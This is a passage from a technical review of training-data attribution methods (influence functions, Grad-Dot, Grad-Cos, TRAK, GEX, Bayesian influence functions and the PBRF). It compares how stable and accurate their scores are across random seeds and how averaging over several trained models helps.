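Nguyen and colleagues found some pairs of images with low p-values in every experiment with convolutional networks, and practically none with the transformer. They advise using attribution scores, and evaluating attribution methods, only on such low-noise pairs. The value of this advice depends on whether the test can identify those pairs.

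With 50 models on each side, there are 2,500 differences. The test divides their variance, s², by 2,500 as if they were independent samples, but they come from only 100 models. If those models were independent, the variance of the mean difference would be s²/50, and its standard error would be about seven times what the test assumes. The models aren't independent either, because checkpoints from the last five epochs of one run have similar weights. If each run counts only once, the test's standard error is too small by a factor of about 16. Both mistakes make the p-values too low.

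The p-values fell as Nguyen and colleagues added checkpoints, and they interpret this drop as a sign of greater stability. Counting every model five times would also have lowered the p-values, because the variance would stay the same while the divisor grew 25-fold.

Another problem makes the p-values too high. Each run without an image starts from the same initial weights as one of the runs with it. Comparing only matching runs would cancel much of the difference between seeds, but comparing every model with every other leaves that difference in s².

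The mean p-values suggest that this second problem is serious. In a valid test, p-values average 0.5 when there is no effect and less when there is one. For leave-one-out retraining on CIFAR-10 they averaged 0.692, so the test probably overstates the noise there. The average for influence functions was also above 0.5. Matching runs can't explain that, because an influence score needs only one model, but it could be due to chance, since all 250,000 pairs depend on the same ten training runs.

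Even with a correct p-value, the threshold would be too lenient for choosing which individual scores to trust. For T = 50, the statistic t is 50 times the mean divided by the standard deviation, so a pair passes at the 5% level with a mean effect as little as 4% of the standard deviation. For such a pair, if the differences follow a bell curve, a single comparison between two of the models would show the correct direction of the effect only about 52% of the time. Elsewhere, Nguyen and colleagues describe reliable pairs as those whose standard deviation is much smaller than the mean effect. That would be a better rule, though applying it still requires training the model several times.

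Another of their experiments shows the effect of noise without relying on the test. They gave 10% of the training images a wrong label and ranked all the images by self-influence, an image's influence score on itself, which tends to be high for mislabelled examples. The share of wrong labels they found by checking the top of the list varied widely among the 50 models. Someone using a single model could therefore find many or few of the errors, depending on the seed.

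### Why a stable score can still be wrong

Grad-Cos had by far the lowest p-values. Their mean on MNIST3 was 0.003, compared with 0.331 for the true leave-one-out effects. Nguyen and colleagues call this overconfident because a score that hardly varies can't accurately represent an effect that varies a lot.

The earlier example, in which a model learns the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10, shows how Grad-Cos can be stable and still leave out most of the important information. If the query is 6, its loss is (w − 6)². Because the model has only one parameter, two gradients must point in the same direction or in opposite directions, so Grad-Cos is always 1 or −1.

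| Example removed | Actual change in query loss | Influence function | Grad-Dot | Grad-Cos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.00 | −3 | −24 | −1 |
| 2 | −2.22 | −2 | −16 | −1 |
| 3 | −1.22 | −1 | −8 | −1 |
| 10 | +12.00 | +6 | +48 | +1 |

Every restart gives exactly the same table. Grad-Cos gets all the signs right, but it gives examples 1, 2 and 3 the same score, even though removing example 1 changes the loss more than twice as much as removing example 3. Grad-Dot gets the order right but the scale wrong.

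Something similar may have happened in K and Søgaard's experiment. If the gradients of two zeros usually point in similar directions and those of a zero and a one in opposite directions, Grad-Cos will split the training images into two groups by class. Every network that has learned the task will produce the same split, which is enough to give a high Pearson correlation even if the order within each class changes from run to run. On CoMNIST with new initial weights, Grad-Cos had a Pearson correlation of 0.963 but an overlap of only 35%, when choosing at random from the correct half of the images would give about 20%. Grad-Dot had a lower correlation, 0.617, but an overlap of 63%.

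Neither group found that more stable scores were more accurate. Nguyen and colleagues averaged each method's scores over their 50 models and found that none of the averages correlated with the average leave-one-out effect. Agreement was better on the low-noise pairs but still weak. The gradient-based scores were much closer to the effect of taking one more training step on an image, which changes the model only slightly.

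K and Søgaard tested accuracy with poisoned data. They added a small mark to 100 training images of one class, gave these images the label of the other class, and checked whether they ranked as the most influential for test images with the same mark. They averaged the scores over 20 networks. All the methods passed on MNIST. On CoMNIST, Grad-Cos passed but influence functions and Grad-Dot failed. Representer point selection, a method based on the network's last layer, also failed, even though its scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.897 between networks with different initial weights. This test only measures whether a method can separate poisoned images from clean ones, so passing it doesn't show that Grad-Cos accurately estimates leave-one-out effects.

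### Measurements on larger datasets

In *From Behavior to Provenance*, Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) found much more stable influence scores. They trained a small transformer for tabular data on 5,000 synthetic classification tasks and scored each task as a single training example. Across different seeds and checkpoints, the rankings from influence functions had an average Spearman correlation of 0.85. The average was 0.80 for TracIn, which sums Grad-Dot over several checkpoints of a run, and 0.78 for TRAK.

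The 0.85 could be so far above K and Søgaard's 0.014 for several reasons. Some of the comparisons may be between checkpoints of the same run, which are likely to agree. Bouadi and colleagues also scored each task against the model's average performance on 22 real datasets instead of a single query, and averaging over queries reduces noise. For example, if the noise in a score has four times the variance of the signal, scores from two runs have a correlation of 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. Averaging over 22 queries that share the same signal but have independent noise raises it to 1/(1 + 4/22), or 0.85. Real queries share only part of their signal, so the gain would usually be smaller.

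Bouadi and colleagues checked the scores by retraining. Removing the 5% of tasks with the highest influence scores lowered the model's average ROC-AUC (a measure of classification accuracy on which guessing scores 0.5) by 0.013, compared with 0.002 for random tasks. They also tested a baseline that scores tasks by how similar the model's internal representations of them are. Its rankings were fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.70, but removing its top 10% of tasks did less harm than removing random ones. Still, the more stable methods in this study were also the more accurate ones.

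Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, worked with much more data. They trained five language models of 67 million parameters that differed only in their initial weights, and used EK-FAC to score 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences for their influence on 15 grammatical phenomena. For each model and phenomenon, they set aside sentences that directly contained the phenomenon, removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest and retrained. For all 15 phenomena in all five models, accuracy fell more than it did after removing randomly chosen similar sentences, by a median of about 12 percentage points.

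A single model's scores were therefore good enough to find a useful group of sentences every time. Each of the 15 scores covers at least 307 test items, so averaging over queries probably helped too. But Dai and colleagues retrained each model from its own initial weights, without the top sentences according to its own scores, so the experiment doesn't test whether those sentences also matter to another model.

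The five rankings agree to some extent. Dai and colleagues give three example sentences, each for a different phenomenon, that are among the top 60,000 for all five models. If the rankings were unrelated, the chance of finding even one such sentence for a given phenomenon would be about 2%.

For still larger models, *PolyPythias* (2025) provides public language models with ten pretraining seeds at each of five sizes. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) used some of the runs with 160 and 410 million parameters. It measured an example's influence by how far the example's gradient step moves the model towards its final weights, without reference to a query. Literary texts were relatively more influential early in training, and scientific and technical texts later. This pattern held across seeds, except in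 one run with known training problems.

At 160 million parameters, Nishida and colleagues varied the initial weights and the data order separately, and the data order made somewhat more difference. K and Søgaard found the opposite for Grad-Dot, as did Nguyen and colleagues for all their scores. Nishida and colleagues' measure follows the training run and depends on when each example appears in training, which may explain the difference. K and Søgaard also found that data order mattered more for a version of TracIn that records the change in loss after every training step. On MNIST, its scores had a correlation of 0.574 between runs with different initial weights and 0.354 between runs with different data orders.

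Nishida and colleagues compared broad types of text, so their results don't show whether individual examples keep their rank. Other recent work doesn't show this either. Vary and colleagues use up to 30 networks trained on all of CIFAR-10 to estimate the noise in scores, but they use the estimate to predict how much averaging will raise the LDS. *f-INE* (2025) reports scores that vary 64% less across three seeds than those of LESS, another gradient-based method. *Under the Influence* used a single seed because of limited computing power.

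| Study | What varied | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| K and Søgaard | Initial weights, data order or batch size, with four trainings each | Scores of 800 to 1,000 training images under two networks | On MNIST with new initial weights, Pearson correlations of 0.023 for influence functions, 0.043 for leave-one-out, 0.782 for Grad-Dot and 0.955 for Grad-Cos |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Initial weights or batches, with ten trainings and five checkpoints of each | Mean effect and spread for every pair of a training and a test image | With new initial weights, mean p-values of 0.352 (MNIST3) and 0.575 (CIFAR-10) for influence functions, and 0.331 and 0.692 for leave-one-out |
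| Bouadi and colleagues | Seeds and checkpoints | Rankings of 5,000 synthetic tasks | Mean Spearman correlation of 0.85 for influence functions |
| Dai and colleagues | Initial weights, with five trainings | Retraining without each model's own top 60,000 sentences or without random ones | Larger loss of accuracy for the top sentences, for all 15 phenomena in all five models |
| Nishida and colleagues | Initial weights and data order, together and separately, with three runs each | Types of text that move a model towards its final weights | Similar patterns across seeds, with somewhat more variation from data order |

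## The case for averaging scores over several trained models

People who use influence scores to clean a dataset usually train a new model on the cleaned data and discard the old one. The examples they remove because they seem mislabelled or biased therefore need to be harmful to other models too, including the new one. K and Søgaard base their case for averaging on this use. Kocijan and Bowman (2020) used influence scores to resample data for transfer learning and found no benefit, which K and Søgaard attribute to scores that don't carry over to a new model.

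On this view the right target is expected influence, and the natural estimate is an average over several trained models. In the earlier case with solutions at w = 2 and w = −2, removing the example 10 changes the query's loss by +1.51 in one solution and by −5.51 in the other. Someone about to train from a random start doesn't know which solution they will get. Their expected squared error is about 12 if they predict the average, −2.00, but about 25 if they use the true effect from one earlier run, because half the time the new run ends in the other solution.

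Park and colleagues average over models for a related reason. By definition, the training data can't explain differences between two runs on the same data, and averaging smooths out these differences.

K and Søgaard define expected influence as an average over all the states that training might pass through, not only over finished models, because an example's influence depends on the network's state when it learns from the example. In practice, they average scores over networks trained with different initial weights and data orders. They acknowledge that this may not be an unbiased sample of states.

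### Two sets of 20 networks

To test whether averages are more stable, K and Søgaard trained two sets of 20 networks on their small MNIST and CoMNIST tasks. They averaged the scores within each set and measured how well the two averages agreed. For comparison, they measured how well single networks agreed, using 50 pairs. The table also includes TracIn and representer point selection.

| Score | MNIST, Pearson, single networks | MNIST, Pearson, averages of 20 | MNIST, overlap of top 10%, single networks | MNIST, overlap of top 10%, averages of 20 | CoMNIST, Pearson, single networks | CoMNIST, Pearson, averages of 20 |
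|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.238 | 0.595 | 17% | 26% | 0.004 | 0.007 |
| Influence function | 0.008 | 0.005 | 29% | 29% | 0.001 | −0.011 |
| TracIn | 0.811 | 0.939 | 62% | 82% | 0.710 | 0.944 |
| Representer point selection | 0.896 | 0.995 | 68% | 93% | 0.500 | 0.943 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.759 | 0.960 | 58% | 87% | 0.532 | 0.865 |
| Grad-Cos | 0.929 | 0.996 | 62% | 89% | 0.988 | 1.000 |

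Averaging made most of the scores much more consistent, but it did not improve the consistency of influence-function scores. Deng and colleagues cite this paper as evidence that averaging greatly improves gradient-based methods, which is fair for Grad-Dot and TracIn but not for influence functions.

A low starting correlation explains only part of the failure. If scores from single networks have a correlation of ρ and their noise is independent, averages over m networks should have a correlation of

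mρ / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For Grad-Dot on MNIST, the formula predicts 0.98, close to the observed 0.960. For influence functions, it predicts 0.14, but the observed value was 0.005. The formula is only a rough guide because the correlations are themselves averages over 200 test images, but these results suggest that averaging is poor at reducing the kind of noise found in influence functions.

### Why averaging failed for influence functions

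The likely cause is again the division by h + λ, the curvature in one direction plus the damping. Suppose h + λ varies evenly between −0.01 and 0.01 from one network to the next. The factor 1/(h + λ) then typically has a size of about 200. But among 20 networks, the denominator closest to zero will be about 0.0005 in size, which gives a factor of about 2,000. Averaging divides this by 20, so that one network still moves the average by about 100, up or down at random.

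Training more networks doesn't solve this, because a larger set tends to include a denominator even closer to zero. In this example, the average has a typical size of about 160 no matter how many networks it includes. The Cauchy distribution behaves the same way. It has no mean, and an average of many draws varies as much as a single draw.

If this is what happened, the scores have no expected value for their average to approach. That would be consistent with their sensitivity to damping. More damping or the use of the Gauss-Newton matrix would keep the denominators away from zero. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against averaging scores from EK-FAC and similar methods, which approximate the Gauss-Newton matrix.

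Averaged influence functions still passed the poisoned-data test on MNIST, though not on CoMNIST. They could pass even with a correlation near zero, because the test also averages over 100 poisoned training images and 100 test images, so a weak tendency can show up even when the individual scores are mostly noise. K and Søgaard rate averaged TracIn, which passed on both datasets, as the best method overall. When they ran the test on each of the 20 networks separately, the results varied a lot.

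### TRAK

Park and colleagues built averaging into their attribution method, TRAK. TRAK treats a trained network as a logistic regression, where statisticians already have a good formula for the effect of removing an example.

Let p be the probability that a classifier gives to the correct class. Park and colleagues work with the output f = log(p/(1 − p)), because the usual loss, −log p, then equals log(1 + e^(−f)), which is the loss of a logistic regression. The first step is to replace f by a linear approximation around the trained weights w*:

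f(z, w) ≈ f(z, w*) + ∇f(z, w*)ᵀ (w − w*)

The network is now a logistic regression whose inputs for an example z are the entries of its gradient, ∇f(z, w*). The gradient has one entry per network weight, often millions in total. The second step randomly projects each gradient to a shorter vector φ(z), typically with a few thousand entries. The projection roughly preserves the dot products between gradients, and the regression depends only on those.

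The third step computes the scores. For a training example zᵢ and a query q, the score is

φ(q)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(zᵢ) (1 − pᵢ)

where the rows of Φ are the projected gradients of all the training examples. The last factor is small for examples that the network already classifies with confidence. Park and colleagues dropped two other parts of the classical formula, including the correction in its denominator, because they didn't improve the results. They point out that an influence function with the Gauss-Newton matrix leads to the same score, so the evidence on TRAK also bears on influence functions.

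In step four, Park and colleagues average over M networks, each trained on a random half of the data and given a new projection. They average the factor 1 − pᵢ and the rest of the formula separately, then multiply the two averages. On CIFAR-2, which contains only the cats and dogs from CIFAR-10, this gave an LDS of 0.499, compared with 0.416 for averaging the finished scores. Averaging the dot products between gradients and then computing one set of scores from them gave only 0.120. Finally, they shrink all the scores towards zero and set the smallest to exactly zero, on the grounds that most predictions depend on only a few training examples.

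Training on random halves of the data helps with duplicates. If one of two identical images is enough for the network, both have a leave-one-out effect of zero in the full dataset. In a random half, the other copy is missing about half the time, so removing one image has, on average, about half the effect of removing both. TRAK therefore estimates an average over smaller datasets as well as seeds, so its target differs slightly from the expected effect of removing an example from the full dataset.

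### What the gains from averaging consist of

The LDS of TRAK rises steeply with the number of models. On CIFAR-2, it was 0.096 with a single model and about five times as high with 100. The values below come from experiments with somewhat different settings, such as projection size, so they give only a rough idea of the curve.

| Dataset | Network | Models averaged | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 | ResNet-9 | 1 | 0.096 |
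| CIFAR-2 | ResNet-9 | 5 | 0.203 |
| CIFAR-2 | ResNet-9 | 100 | 0.516 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-9 | 20 | 0.271 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-9 | 100 | 0.413 |
| QNLI (questions and answers) | BERT | 10 | 0.416 |
| QNLI (questions and answers) | BERT | 100 | 0.589 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 100 | 0.188 |

Each additional model uses a new projection and a new half of the data as well as a new seed, so not all of this gain comes from averaging over seeds. The curve therefore overstates how much training randomness alone hurts a single model's scores.

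TRAK also seems to be noisier than other methods. Vary and colleagues tested ensembles for TRAK, EK-FAC, TracIn and a method based on unrolling. With two models, they could usually predict the LDS of a larger ensemble to within 0.008. On CIFAR-10, TRAK scores varied so much between single models that they needed five. Averaging helps less when a method has less noise, so it is unlikely to give EK-FAC a fivefold improvement.

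Averaging doesn't fix a score that measures the wrong thing. When Park and colleagues left out the matrix (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹, which corrects for curvature, the LDS on CIFAR-2 fell from 0.499 to 0.056. TracIn, which also lacks this correction, scored 0.056 with 100 models, lower than TRAK with one. Averaging may make scores without the correction very consistent, as it did for Grad-Dot on MNIST, but on CIFAR-2 they barely predict the results of retraining.

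Park and colleagues also tested TRAK's averaged scores by retraining CLIP, a model that matches images to captions. They removed the 400 training examples with the highest scores for a given image and caption, less than 0.5% of the data, and trained again from scratch. The similarity the model assigned to the pair fell by 0.36 on average over ten runs, compared with 0.11 when they removed the 400 most similar examples instead.

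In a second test, they fine-tuned a language model on short texts and chose 50 facts it had learned from them. Removing the texts with the highest TRAK scores and fine-tuning again lowered accuracy on these facts by 34%, compared with 12% for removing the texts that state the facts. In both tests the scores carried over to newly trained models, as the argument for expected influence requires. The tests don't show how much of this success comes from averaging.

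### Training less for each model

The simplest way to save computation is to stop training early. With 100 models on CIFAR-10, TRAK had an LDS of 0.308 after 25 epochs of training, 0.265 after 10 epochs and 0.100 after one. Cutting the training by 60% lowered the LDS by about 14%.

Deng and colleagues propose two methods that reuse trained models. The first leaves dropout on after training, when developers normally turn it off. Each random choice of units to switch off gives a slightly different network, and they average the scores over many of these networks without further training.

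TRAK got a higher LDS with five trained networks and their dropout variants than with 25 separately trained networks, and it required 80% less training. This held for a small fully connected network on MNIST and for two networks on CIFAR-2. For a transformer that generates music, one trained model with dropout variants did better than ten separately trained models.

They also tried this with influence functions on 5,000 MNIST images, and one network with dropout variants matched the LDS of ten separate networks. They ran this test only on MNIST because influence functions, Grad-Dot and Grad-Cos weren't accurate enough in the harder settings to be worth comparing.

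Dropout reduces training time but not scoring time, because the gradients must be recomputed for every variant. The second method reduces both by training one base model, then fine-tuning several copies with LoRA, each on a random half of the data. On the music transformer, one base model with three LoRA copies had about the same LDS as five separate models. It took 78.4% less time to train and 60.5% less time to score, and stored 79.6% fewer parameters. Deng and colleagues tested LoRA only on this transformer, with 5,000 training sequences.

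### Continuing to train a finished model

Both methods work best when the developer can train at least one model for the purpose. In *GEX* (2023), Kim, Kim and Yang start from a finished model, such as one downloaded from the internet. They continue training it in several separate or successive stretches and save the network at the end of each. For every saved network, they record how much the loss on each example has changed since the start. The score for two examples is the average product of their changes in loss, so it is high when the two losses tend to move together.

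Kim and colleagues prove that this is closely related to an influence function. If we draw weights from a normal distribution centred on the trained weights, with the inverse curvature H⁻¹ as its covariance matrix, and approximate each change in loss linearly, the average product of the changes is exactly ∇L(q, w)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, w). This is the influence function without the factor 1/n.

In the example of the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10, the trained weight is 4 and the curvature is 2, so the bell curve has a variance of 1/2. At w = 4, the gradient is −12 for the example 10 and −4 for a query at 6. The average product is 12 × 4 × 1/2 = 24, and dividing by n = 4 gives 6, the same influence score as before.

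Real losses are nonlinear, and Kim and colleagues argue that the linear approximation hides the difference between typical and unusual examples. But using the real losses with the same bell curve doesn't work, because the inverse curvature is huge in directions where the loss is almost flat, so the sampled weights end up far from the trained ones. These directions don't affect the linear approximation, but the real losses change a great deal that far out. On a toy dataset, this version ranked influential examples below typical ones, and more damping didn't help because the flat directions still dominated. Continued training avoids the problem because it doesn't use the inverse curvature.

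Kim and colleagues tested the method mainly by using self-influence to find mislabelled examples. They gave 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images a wrong label and measured average precision, which is 100% if all the wrong labels come first in the ranking and about 10% if the order is random. GEX reached 98.3% with 32 saved networks and 96.3% with four. A version of TracIn reached 44.3%.

Averaging explains little of these excellent results. When Kim and colleagues used the same 32 networks with the linear approximation, average precision fell to 18.3%, so the improvement comes from using the real changes in loss. The experiments also don't establish that GEX estimates expected influence well, because finding wrong labels is easier than predicting how removing an image would affect a particular query.

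### Sampling around one trained model

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, start from a similar idea but choose the nearby models in a more principled way. Instead of asking how one set of weights would change, they consider a probability distribution over weights, in which weights with a lower training loss are more likely. If the loss on each example zᵢ has a weight βᵢ, the probability of w is proportional to exp(−Σ βᵢ L(zᵢ, w)). Differentiating the average loss on a query with respect to βᵢ gives

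dE[L(q, w)]/dβᵢ = −Cov(L(zᵢ, w), L(q, w))

One can estimate the effect of an example without inverting a curvature matrix, by sampling weights and checking whether the example's loss rises and falls together with the query's loss. In the example of the mean, the predicted effect of removing 10 is 6.03, almost the same as the influence function's 6. The true effect is 12, so this method still has the bias that comes from assuming a small change.

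Sampling from the whole distribution would cover many different solutions and give a kind of expected influence, but it isn't feasible for a large network. Kreer and colleagues therefore add a penalty on the distance from the trained weights, which keeps the samples near one solution. To a first approximation, this gives an influence function with damping set by the strength of the penalty. They draw the samples by continuing to train the network on small batches while adding random noise and pulling the weights back towards their trained values.

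On CIFAR-10, this local method had about the same LDS as EK-FAC, slightly higher for small datasets and slightly lower for large ones, and both did better than TRAK. When Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M, a small language model, EK-FAC did better than the local method, which they attribute to the difficulty of sampling in language models. The usual guarantees that the sampler reaches the right distribution may not hold for neural networks, and there is no established way to choose the penalty's strength. Drawing more samples reduces noise in the estimate but doesn't correct errors from either problem.

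### Can nearby models replace separate starts?

In the example with solutions at 2 and −2, they can't. Every model sampled near 2 gives a score of around +0.75, and no number of such samples will reveal that the score near −2 is −3.75. More generally, suppose one trains from I different starts and makes D variants of each trained model. If B is the variance between starts and V is the variance among variants of the same model, the variance of the average is

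B/I + V/(I × D)

More variants reduce only the second term.

Yet Deng and colleagues found that five starts with dropout variants did better than 25 separate starts. If the variants only averaged away noise, differences between starts could make up at most a fifth of the total variance. That share seems too low, because in K and Søgaard's MNIST experiment, changing the initial weights added about three times as much noise to Grad-Dot as changing the data order did.

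A more plausible explanation is that dropout also changes what the score measures. A network with all its units switched on has no dropout noise to average away. Averaging over variants gives a different, smoother score, which may be less biased. In the same paper, Deng and colleagues got almost the same LDS for TRAK when they used the variants only for the factor 1 − pᵢ and took all the gradients from the original network, which supports this explanation. The benefit may therefore come largely from better estimates of how well the network has learned each training example, and only partly from imitating other training runs. One could test this by building two dropout ensembles from different starts and checking whether they agree, as K and Søgaard did with their two sets of 20 networks.

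Kreer and colleagues keep their samples close to the final trained model because, they write, researchers often care most about influence in that model. They don't intend the samples to replace separate starts. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), which uses the same method, also describes local sampling as a way to study a specific trained model. On CIFAR-10, sampling near one solution showed no sign of bringing the large gains of a full ensemble, since its LDS was about the same as EK-FAC's.

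A compromise is to train a few models separately and average scores over several checkpoints from each. Park and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by averaging TRAK scores over 100 checkpoints each time, while varying the number of training runs the checkpoints came from. Ten runs with ten checkpoints each did nearly as well as 100 runs with one checkpoint each, with an LDS of 0.350 compared with 0.355. With five runs, the LDS fell to 0.329.

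## The case that one model is enough because the score answers a local question

Bae and colleagues found that influence scores are a poor estimate of what leave-one-out retraining would do, but a good estimate of a more local effect, which is how one particular trained network would change if an example counted for less and the network had to stay close to its present weights and outputs. Because this effect concerns a single network, estimating it doesn't require a second one. Averaging scores over several models makes sense if the differences between the models are noise, but this work suggests that they may not be.

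### Five steps from retraining to an influence score

Bae and colleagues trained a network, picked 20 training examples at random, and worked out the effect of removing each one in six ways. These form a chain from full retraining to the influence score, and each step changes one thing:

1. Retrain from the original initial weights without the example.
2. Start from the trained weights instead and train further without the example. The resulting difference is the warm-start gap.
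3. Add a penalty for moving away from the trained weights, which has the same effect as damping. This creates the proximity gap.
4. Replace the training loss with a penalty for changing the network's outputs, so that an unfinished network doesn't simply go on learning. This creates the non-convergence gap, and the result is the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF.
5. Replace the network with a linear approximation and the loss with a quadratic one. This creates the linearisation error.
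6. Compute the result with LiSSA instead of solving for it directly. This creates the solver error.

Bae and colleagues call the effect of a step a "gap" if the step changes the question being asked, and an "error" if it only makes the calculation less exact. They measured each as the average distance between the two networks' outputs on the training data.

| Network and data | Warm-start gap | Proximity gap | Non-convergence gap | Linearisation error | Solver error |
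|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two medical datasets | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Fully connected, Concrete | 0.079 | 0.002 | 0.082 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Fully connected, Energy | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.016 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.208 | 0.006 | 0.211 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Fully connected, FashionMNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
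| LeNet, MNIST | 7.434 | 5.393 | 3.748 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| AlexNet, MNIST | 13.403 | 0.001 | 0.118 | 0.000 | 0.013 |
| VGG13, MNIST | 7.389 | 4.872 | 8.601 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Small transformer, news text | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

The networks have different kinds of output, so the numbers are only comparable within a row. Logistic regression has a single minimum and the researchers trained it to convergence, so all five terms vanish. In the neural networks, the gaps are usually far larger than the errors. The same holds for the four convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, where the proximity and non-convergence gaps ranged from 2.9 to 6.5 and no error exceeded 0.08. The transformer is a partial exception because its linearisation error is about a sixth of its smallest gap.

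The warm-start gap is large even though Bae and colleagues retrained from the same initial weights and kept the same data order for the length of the original training. The gap would probably be even larger with a new seed.

These distances don't add up to the total mismatch, because two steps can move the outputs in opposite directions. For the fully connected network on MNIST, the distance between retraining and the influence score could be anything from about 0 to 0.43. A small error in the table also doesn't mean the scores are accurate. Removing one example among thousands barely changes a network that must stay near its current weights, so even a bad estimate of the change would give nearly the right outputs.

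Bae and colleagues then varied one setting at a time, using the fully connected network and a tenth of MNIST:

- **Width:** As they widened the network from 16 to 8,192 units, the linearisation error fell. Wide networks behave more like linear models.
- **Depth:** Between 1 and 15 layers, they saw no strong relationship between depth and any of the terms, unlike Basu and colleagues.
- **Training time:** Between 100 and 9,000 epochs, longer training reduced the non-convergence gap.
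- **Weight decay:** More weight decay reduced the overall mismatch.
- **Damping:** More damping reduced both errors but widened the proximity gap.
- **Number of examples removed:** Removing more examples sharply raised the linearisation error and widened the warm-start gap.

### The proximal Bregman response function

Write w* for the weights at the end of training, whether or not training has converged, and yᵢ(w) for the network's output on training example i. The PBRF for an example z gives the weights that result when z loses a weight of ε:

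w(ε) minimises (1/n) Σ Dᵢ(yᵢ(w), yᵢ(w*)) − ε L(z, w) + (λ/2) ‖w − w*‖²

The middle term, −ε L(z, w), removes some of the example's loss. At ε = 1/n, it removes the example's whole share of the average.

The sum is a penalty for changing the network's outputs on the training data. Dᵢ is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far a convex function rises above a straight line that touches it at one point. If ℓᵢ(y) is the loss on example i as a function of the output y, then

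Dᵢ(y, y*) = ℓᵢ(y) − ℓᵢ(y*) − ℓᵢ′(y*)(y − y*)

This is never negative, and it is zero when the output stays the same. For the squared loss, it is (y − y*)². For cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, minimising it amounts to training the network on its own predicted probabilities instead of the true labels.

The last term penalises changes to the weights, and λ is the damping. The penalty limits the weights more in directions with low curvature. With λ at 0.001, the value in most of these experiments, the weights complete 91% of their shift in a direction with a curvature of 0.01 but only 9% where the curvature is 0.0001. Stopping training early has a similar effect, so the penalty can be seen as a substitute for a short training run.

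The PBRF includes an output penalty because networks rarely converge. Suppose a model is learning the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10, and training stops at w = 1, before w reaches the mean of 4. If training continues without the 10, w rises to 2, even though removing the 10 lowers the mean. The rise comes entirely from the unfinished training. The PBRF's output penalty here is (w − 1)², which is smallest at w = 1, so w stays there until the 10 is downweighted. With no damping, removing the 10 then takes w from 1 to −2. This shift of −3 is in the right direction but larger than the −2 difference between the two fully trained models, because the loss on the 10 has a larger gradient at w = 1 than at w = 4.

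### Why the damped Gauss-Newton matrix appears

The influence formula follows from the PBRF by the same steps as before, but with a different curvature matrix. The curvature of Dᵢ with respect to the weights has two parts. One is JᵢᵀHᵢJᵢ, where Jᵢ records how the outputs change with the weights and Hᵢ is the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs. The other is the slope of Dᵢ multiplied by the curvature of the outputs themselves. At w*, Dᵢ is at its minimum and has no slope, so the second part disappears. Averaging the first part over the training data gives the Gauss-Newton matrix G, and the weight penalty adds λ to its diagonal:

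dw/dε = (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, w*)

Multiplying by the query's gradient and setting ε to 1/n gives the usual damped influence score. For the PBRF, G + λI is the exact curvature at w* rather than a substitute for the Hessian, and the formula doesn't require a converged network.

The formula is still only a first-order estimate. In the example that stopped at w = 1, it gives a shift of −2.25, while the PBRF gives −3. The formula does not account for the curvature lost by removing the 10, as in the fully trained case.

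The PBRF has since become a common way to explain influence functions. A review of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), presents it as a way to avoid the original formula's unrealistic assumptions. Schioppa and colleagues addressed the same assumptions differently, by proving that if H has an inverse, there is a point near the trained weights where the altered loss has the same gradient as the original loss had at those weights, and that the ordinary formula gives the direction towards that point. Their proof doesn't require a convex loss, but they stress that retraining isn't guaranteed to reach that point.

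### How well the scores match each target

Bae and colleagues tested the scores themselves by comparing predicted changes in test loss with the changes from retraining, further training and the PBRF. Each cell gives the Pearson correlation followed by the Spearman correlation.

| Network and data | Retraining from scratch | Further training | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, Concrete | −0.11 / 0.12 | 0.09 / 0.11 | 0.93 / 0.94 |
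| Fully connected, Energy | 0.03 / 0.04 | 0.09 / 0.13 | 0.97 / 0.91 |
| Fully connected, FashionMNIST | 0.16 / 0.00 | 0.06 / 0.07 | 0.90 / 0.92 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | −0.55 / 0.01 | 0.22 / 0.35 | 0.98 / 0.99 |
| LeNet, MNIST | −0.19 / 0.12 | 0.32 / 0.25 | 0.93 / 0.52 |
| AlexNet, MNIST | −0.16 / −0.08 | 0.51 / 0.58 | 0.99 / 0.99 |
| VGG13, MNIST | 0.45 / −0.07 | −0.28 / −0.51 | 0.98 / 0.77 |
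| ResNet-20, MNIST | 0.09 / −0.06 | 0.02 / 0.09 | 0.81 / 0.76 |

For the fully connected network on MNIST, another table in the paper lists the correlation with retraining from scratch as −0.10 instead of −0.55, and the correlation with the PBRF as 0.91 instead of 0.99. In both tables, the scores follow the PBRF closely but do not follow retraining.

In some convolutional networks, the influence scores' ranking of examples matches the PBRF's less closely. LeNet's Spearman correlation with the PBRF is only 0.52, even though its two errors in the earlier table were 0.000 and 0.001. With 20 removed examples, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from about 0.1 to 0.8.

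Bae and colleagues retrained once for each removed example, without averaging over seeds, so noise in the retraining results could account for some of the mismatch between those results and the influence scores.

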